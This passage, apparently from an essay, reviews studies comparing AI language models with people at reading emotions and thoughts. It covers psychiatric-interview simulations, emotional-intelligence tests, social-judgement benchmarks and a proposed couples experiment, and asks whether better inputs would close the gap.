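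The empathy scores are less trustworthy. Yang and colleagues trained an AI evaluator to produce them, but checked its agreement with experts only on replies from models, not clinicians. The clinicians also probably knew the patient was a program and saw no reason to comfort it. Even the best score was only 2.16 out of 5.

In one exchange, a patient said they were always anxious and sometimes heard strange sounds. GPT-5.5's reply was a question about whether the sounds were like a whisper in the ear or came from outside. The reply from another model, Qwen3-14B, described the experience as frightening and exhausting, reassured the patient that they were not alone, and invited them to say more. The evaluator gave Qwen3-14B 4 out of 5 for empathy and gave GPT-5.5 a 1. But GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the relevant facts in that case and Qwen3-14B only 7.5%. The patient may be hallucinating, so the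 blunt question is arguably the more caring reply, though a good psychiatrist would say something kind before asking it.

The two abilities also differed in the study of emotional intelligence by Lv and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did well on fixed-answer questions and badly in conversation. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between test accuracy and conversation rating is about −0.3 in both English and Chinese. With so few models, this is compatible with no relationship at all, but it does not support the idea that models that recognise emotions better also respond to them better.

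Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the nine contestants, judged the conversational replies, which affects how much weight this result deserves. The researchers chose it after checking several candidate judges against professional counsellors, partly because it penalised replies that were correct but formulaic. Despite its low rating, GPT-5 came second in English for helping the user cope, though it came last for matching the user's mood and for sounding natural. Its problem may have been its manner more than its grasp of the situation, but manner can matter a great deal to someone who has just been hurt.

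### Whether better inputs would close the gap

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that such comparisons are unfair because a friend sees the person's face, hears their voice and remembers the last ten years, while a chatbot gets a few typed lines. On this view, a system with a camera, a microphone and a record of the friendship could read the person at least as well as the friend does.

Some evidence supports this. The formula of Youyou and colleagues improved with every additional like. Sight and sound also carry information that a transcript leaves out. Hall describes an older test of how well people interpret social scenes, in which Archer and Akert gave some participants only a typed transcript. They concluded that the words did not contribute to accuracy. Words probably matter more in Ickes's procedure, where people guess specific thoughts that the conversation may have prompted.

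Better access to the past also helped in *LUDIUS*. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a tool for looking up facts about the residents, its success rate in the three households rose from 67.0% to 77.4%. Without the tool, the model had already been reading the full text of every earlier scene, so the improvement came from picking out what was relevant. The models' weakness in theory of mind is also hard to attribute to missing history, since they had the same record in those episodes.

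A lack of sight and hearing doesn't fully explain the results in *MentalHospital* either. The simulated patients' replies described their behaviour as well as giving their words, but GPT-5.5 still recovered only 56% of the facts about mental status, such as mood, speech and thinking, compared with 85% of those about the main complaint. Some mental status facts come out only if the interviewer asks about them, and asking the right question is a separate skill from seeing and hearing the patient.

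The clearest evidence comes from a part of *Social Arena* in which people and models had the same text. Wang and colleagues took 152 pairs of replies to social scenes and had experts decide whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. Individual human annotators agreed with the experts 84% of the time, while four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed 43% to 45% of the time. The annotators' written reasons matched the experts' reasons in 76% of cases, while the models' reasons matched them in 16% to 25%.

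The annotators had been trained, and the experts followed the same guidelines, which must have helped them agree. In *HEART*, models agreed with people far more often about which of two supportive messages was better. The four-way choice is harder because it also requires deciding whether a reply is good enough. Still, the readers all had the same text, so not hearing the person's voice or knowing their past cannot explain a gap of about 40 points between them.

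More information about a person also did little to improve the digital twins. It helps only if a system has learned what the information indicates, as the formula had for likes. To learn this for a friendship, a system would need years of messages and conversations, and a record of what each person was thinking at the time. Hardly anyone has supplied such data. Companion chatbots hold long histories with their users, but they receive only the user's account of a quarrel and seldom any thoughts the user decided not to type. Collecting the rest would require the consent of everyone in the user's life, and many would have good reasons to refuse.

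Ickes's procedure could test how much such records would add. Consenting couples would have a recorded conversation and note their thoughts as usual. A model would then guess those thoughts from the transcript alone, from the transcript and video, and finally with several years of the couple's messages as well. The researchers would compare its scores with those of the spouse and of a stranger watching the same recording. If the video and messages brought the model up to the spouse's level, its present weakness would be mostly a lack of information. If the messages helped as little as 500 questionnaire answers helped the digital twins, the model would lack the spouse's ability to use such records.
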